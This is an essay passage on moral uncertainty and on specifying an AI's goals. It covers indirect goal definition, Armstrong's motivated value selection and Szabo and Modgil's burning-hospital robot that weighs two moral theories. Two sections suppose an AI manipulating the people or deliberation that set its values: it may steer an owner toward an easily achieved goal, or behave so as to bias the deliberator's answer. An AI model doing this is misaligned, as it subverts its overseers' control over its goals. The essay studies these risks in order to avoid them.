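Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay from Christiano's blog on AI control, describes how to act on such estimates. Let U′(a) be how good he would judge action a to be after an idealized process of reflection. An agent that doesn't know U′(a) can choose the action with the highest expected U′(a). If it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he would value A at 10 after reflection and a 40 percent chance that he would value it at −10, A's expected value is 2, as it was for the agent with two moral theories. The agent could also ask a person who is good at predicting such judgments, and the table above gives the value of doing so.

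If the reflection judges actions instead of whole worlds, it has to work out what each action would lead to. The essay responds that the reflection only needs to be as wise as the AI, because the AI won't choose an action for a wonderful effect it can't foresee, however well the reflection understands that effect.

Defining the goal indirectly still requires moral choices. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that somebody must decide whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. They must also decide whether the simulated person should get hungry, since hunger makes people less charitable, but knowing what it is like may be part of what makes them care about others. These choices would matter less if nearly everyone reached the same conclusions after enough reflection. The post describes this as possible, but too uncertain to stake the future on.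 It also warns that maximizing a slightly wrong function could produce a very different outcome from maximizing the right one, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

A further objection is that the AI might influence the result of the deliberation, even though the deliberation is a mathematical object that nobody runs. A careful deliberator would want to know what the AI will do with her answer. If she models how it would respond to each utility function, her answer depends on how the AI is disposed to behave. The AI could then do well by its own standard if it responded badly to every function except one that is easy to satisfy. Forbidding the deliberator to model the AI would prevent this, but then she would be choosing a goal for a system she is not allowed to examine.

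Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies how agents that learn their values as they go can have a reason to manipulate what they learn. Suppose an agent will ask its owner on Friday whether to pursue goal X or goal Y, and expects to achieve 100 units of X or 10 units of Y. If it counts a unit of either goal equally, it gains 90 units by steering the owner towards X. Armstrong gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem entirely. It won't manipulate its owner because it has nothing to gain from one answer over another, though presumably it also has no reason to stop anyone else from doing so.

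Other researchers would leave the deliberation to actual people. A contributor to *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a discussion of the Alignment Research Center's work on AI safety, hopes that AI will give people the time and safety to figure out what they want while keeping options open. Every proposal the contributor has seen to replace ordinary moral deliberation with AI has seemed "really bad" to them.

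### The robot and the two rooms

Szabo and Modgil describe a robot that gives a moral theory less weight wherever that theory's calculations are unreliable. The robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade, and it can deal with only one of two fires. Insulin is in the left room and an unconscious patient is in the right. The robot's utilitarian calculation favors the left room because it predicts that the blockade will last and keep insulin scarce. With more time and computing power, the robot would have found that the blockade will probably end soon. A rule of going wherever someone is in immediate danger favors the right room and needs no forecast.

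The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in the rule-based theory. For each option, it multiplies its credence in each theory by a reliability score between 0 and 1, then rescales the products so they add up to 1. Utilitarianism scores 0.1 for the left room, and all the other scores are 1. The products for the left room are therefore 0.06 and 0.40, which rescale to about 0.13 and 0.87. For the right room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

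Szabo and Modgil then score the left room 1 and the right room 0 on utilitarianism, and 0 and 3 on the rule-based theory. A second formula, which replaces each product with the smaller of the credence and the reliability score, gives adjusted credences for the left room of 0.2 in utilitarianism and 0.8 in the rule-based theory. The weighted averages are then 0.2 for the left room and 1.2 for the right, so the robot saves the patient. It would also have saved the patient without the adjustment, because the original credences give averages of 0.6 and 1.2.

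The adjustment does change the choice in the second case, which replaces the rule-based theory with two-level utilitarianism. This theory has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, but the robot has to calculate the value of the insulin. The theory's reliability is therefore 1 for the right room and 0.1 for the left. The robot is now so limited that ordinary act utilitarianism has a reliability of 0.1 for both rooms.

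| | Left: score | Left: adjusted credence | Right: score | Right: adjusted credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Average | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The robot goes right although both theories rank the left room higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires respecting a ranking that all the theories share. Szabo and Modgil prove that such violations can occur whenever credences can vary freely with context and the rule for combining theories responds to credences as averaging does.

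They argue that the result is less strange than it looks because it is a form of Simpson's paradox. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted a higher proportion of men overall, although four of its six largest departments admitted a higher proportion of women. To use invented figures, suppose an easy department admits 80 percent of women and 75 percent of men, and a hard one admits 20 percent of women and 15 percent of men. If 80 out of 100 men and 20 out of 100 women apply to the easy department, and the rest apply to the hard one, the university admits 63 men and 32 women. The theories correspond to the departments, and the credences to the shares of applicants.

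The comparison explains how the reversal arises, but it doesn't show that the robot should act on it. At Berkeley, the overall figure was misleading, so anyone who wanted to know whether departments favored men had to look at each one. By analogy, the robot should distrust the average and go by the theories' separate rankings.

The average also depends on where a theory's zero point is set, which should not matter. If we add 10 to both of act utilitarianism's scores, the theory still ranks the rooms in the same order, with the same gap between them. But the averages become 8.2 for the left room and about 3.9 for the right, so the robot now saves the insulin. An ordinary average doesn't have this problem because it uses the same credences for every option. In the original case, the right room won largely because the robot gave less weight to a theory that happened to score that room at 0.

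A simpler remedy is to treat the unreliable forecast as uncertainty about facts. Suppose the left room scores 1 on act utilitarianism and 4 on two-level utilitarianism if the blockade lasts, but −3 and 0 if it ends soon. A robot that knows its forecast is little better than a guess should give each possibility a probability of about one half. The left room's expected scores are then about −1 and 2, against 0 and 3 for the right room. Both theories now favor saving the patient in the right room, so the robot can do so without overruling either.

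### Whether difficulty counts against a theory

Szabo and Modgil use "credence" for how much support a theory has or how well it suits a situation, so lowering it does not imply that the theory is less likely to be true. They don't claim that agents ought to adjust their credences by either formula. It would be odd to treat the robot's limits as evidence about morality, since a faster processor would make its utilitarian calculations more reliable without making utilitarianism more probable.

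The difficulty of using a moral theory can be evidence against it for someone who thinks that a true theory might have to be usable. Suppose she has a credence of 0.2 in that requirement and, independently, 0.5 in each of two theories, T and a simpler rival. Discovering that nobody can use T rules out the combination in which T is true and the requirement holds, which had a credence of 0.1. If the discovery was equally likely under each of the other three combinations, her credence in T falls from 0.5 to 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44. Her credence in the requirement also falls, from 0.2 to about 0.11, because T might be true even though nobody can use it. The evidence against T is therefore weak unless she was fairly confident of the requirement beforehand.

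It is weaker still if T's rivals are just as hard to apply. Any theory that gives some weight to distant consequences faces the problem of cluelessness, so that problem gives her little reason to prefer one such theory to another. But where no one can define the rankings of infinite streams, there is some reason to doubt that a single correct ranking exists. Many rankings meet the same requirements but disagree about particular streams, and no one can state which is supposed to be correct. A long calculation, by contrast, has a definite answer even if nobody can finish it.

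When a theory is difficult to apply, people can also gather less evidence for it. Nobody can check Oesterheld's formula against cases, so even someone who finds its premises attractive should be less confident in it than in a theory that has passed many such checks.
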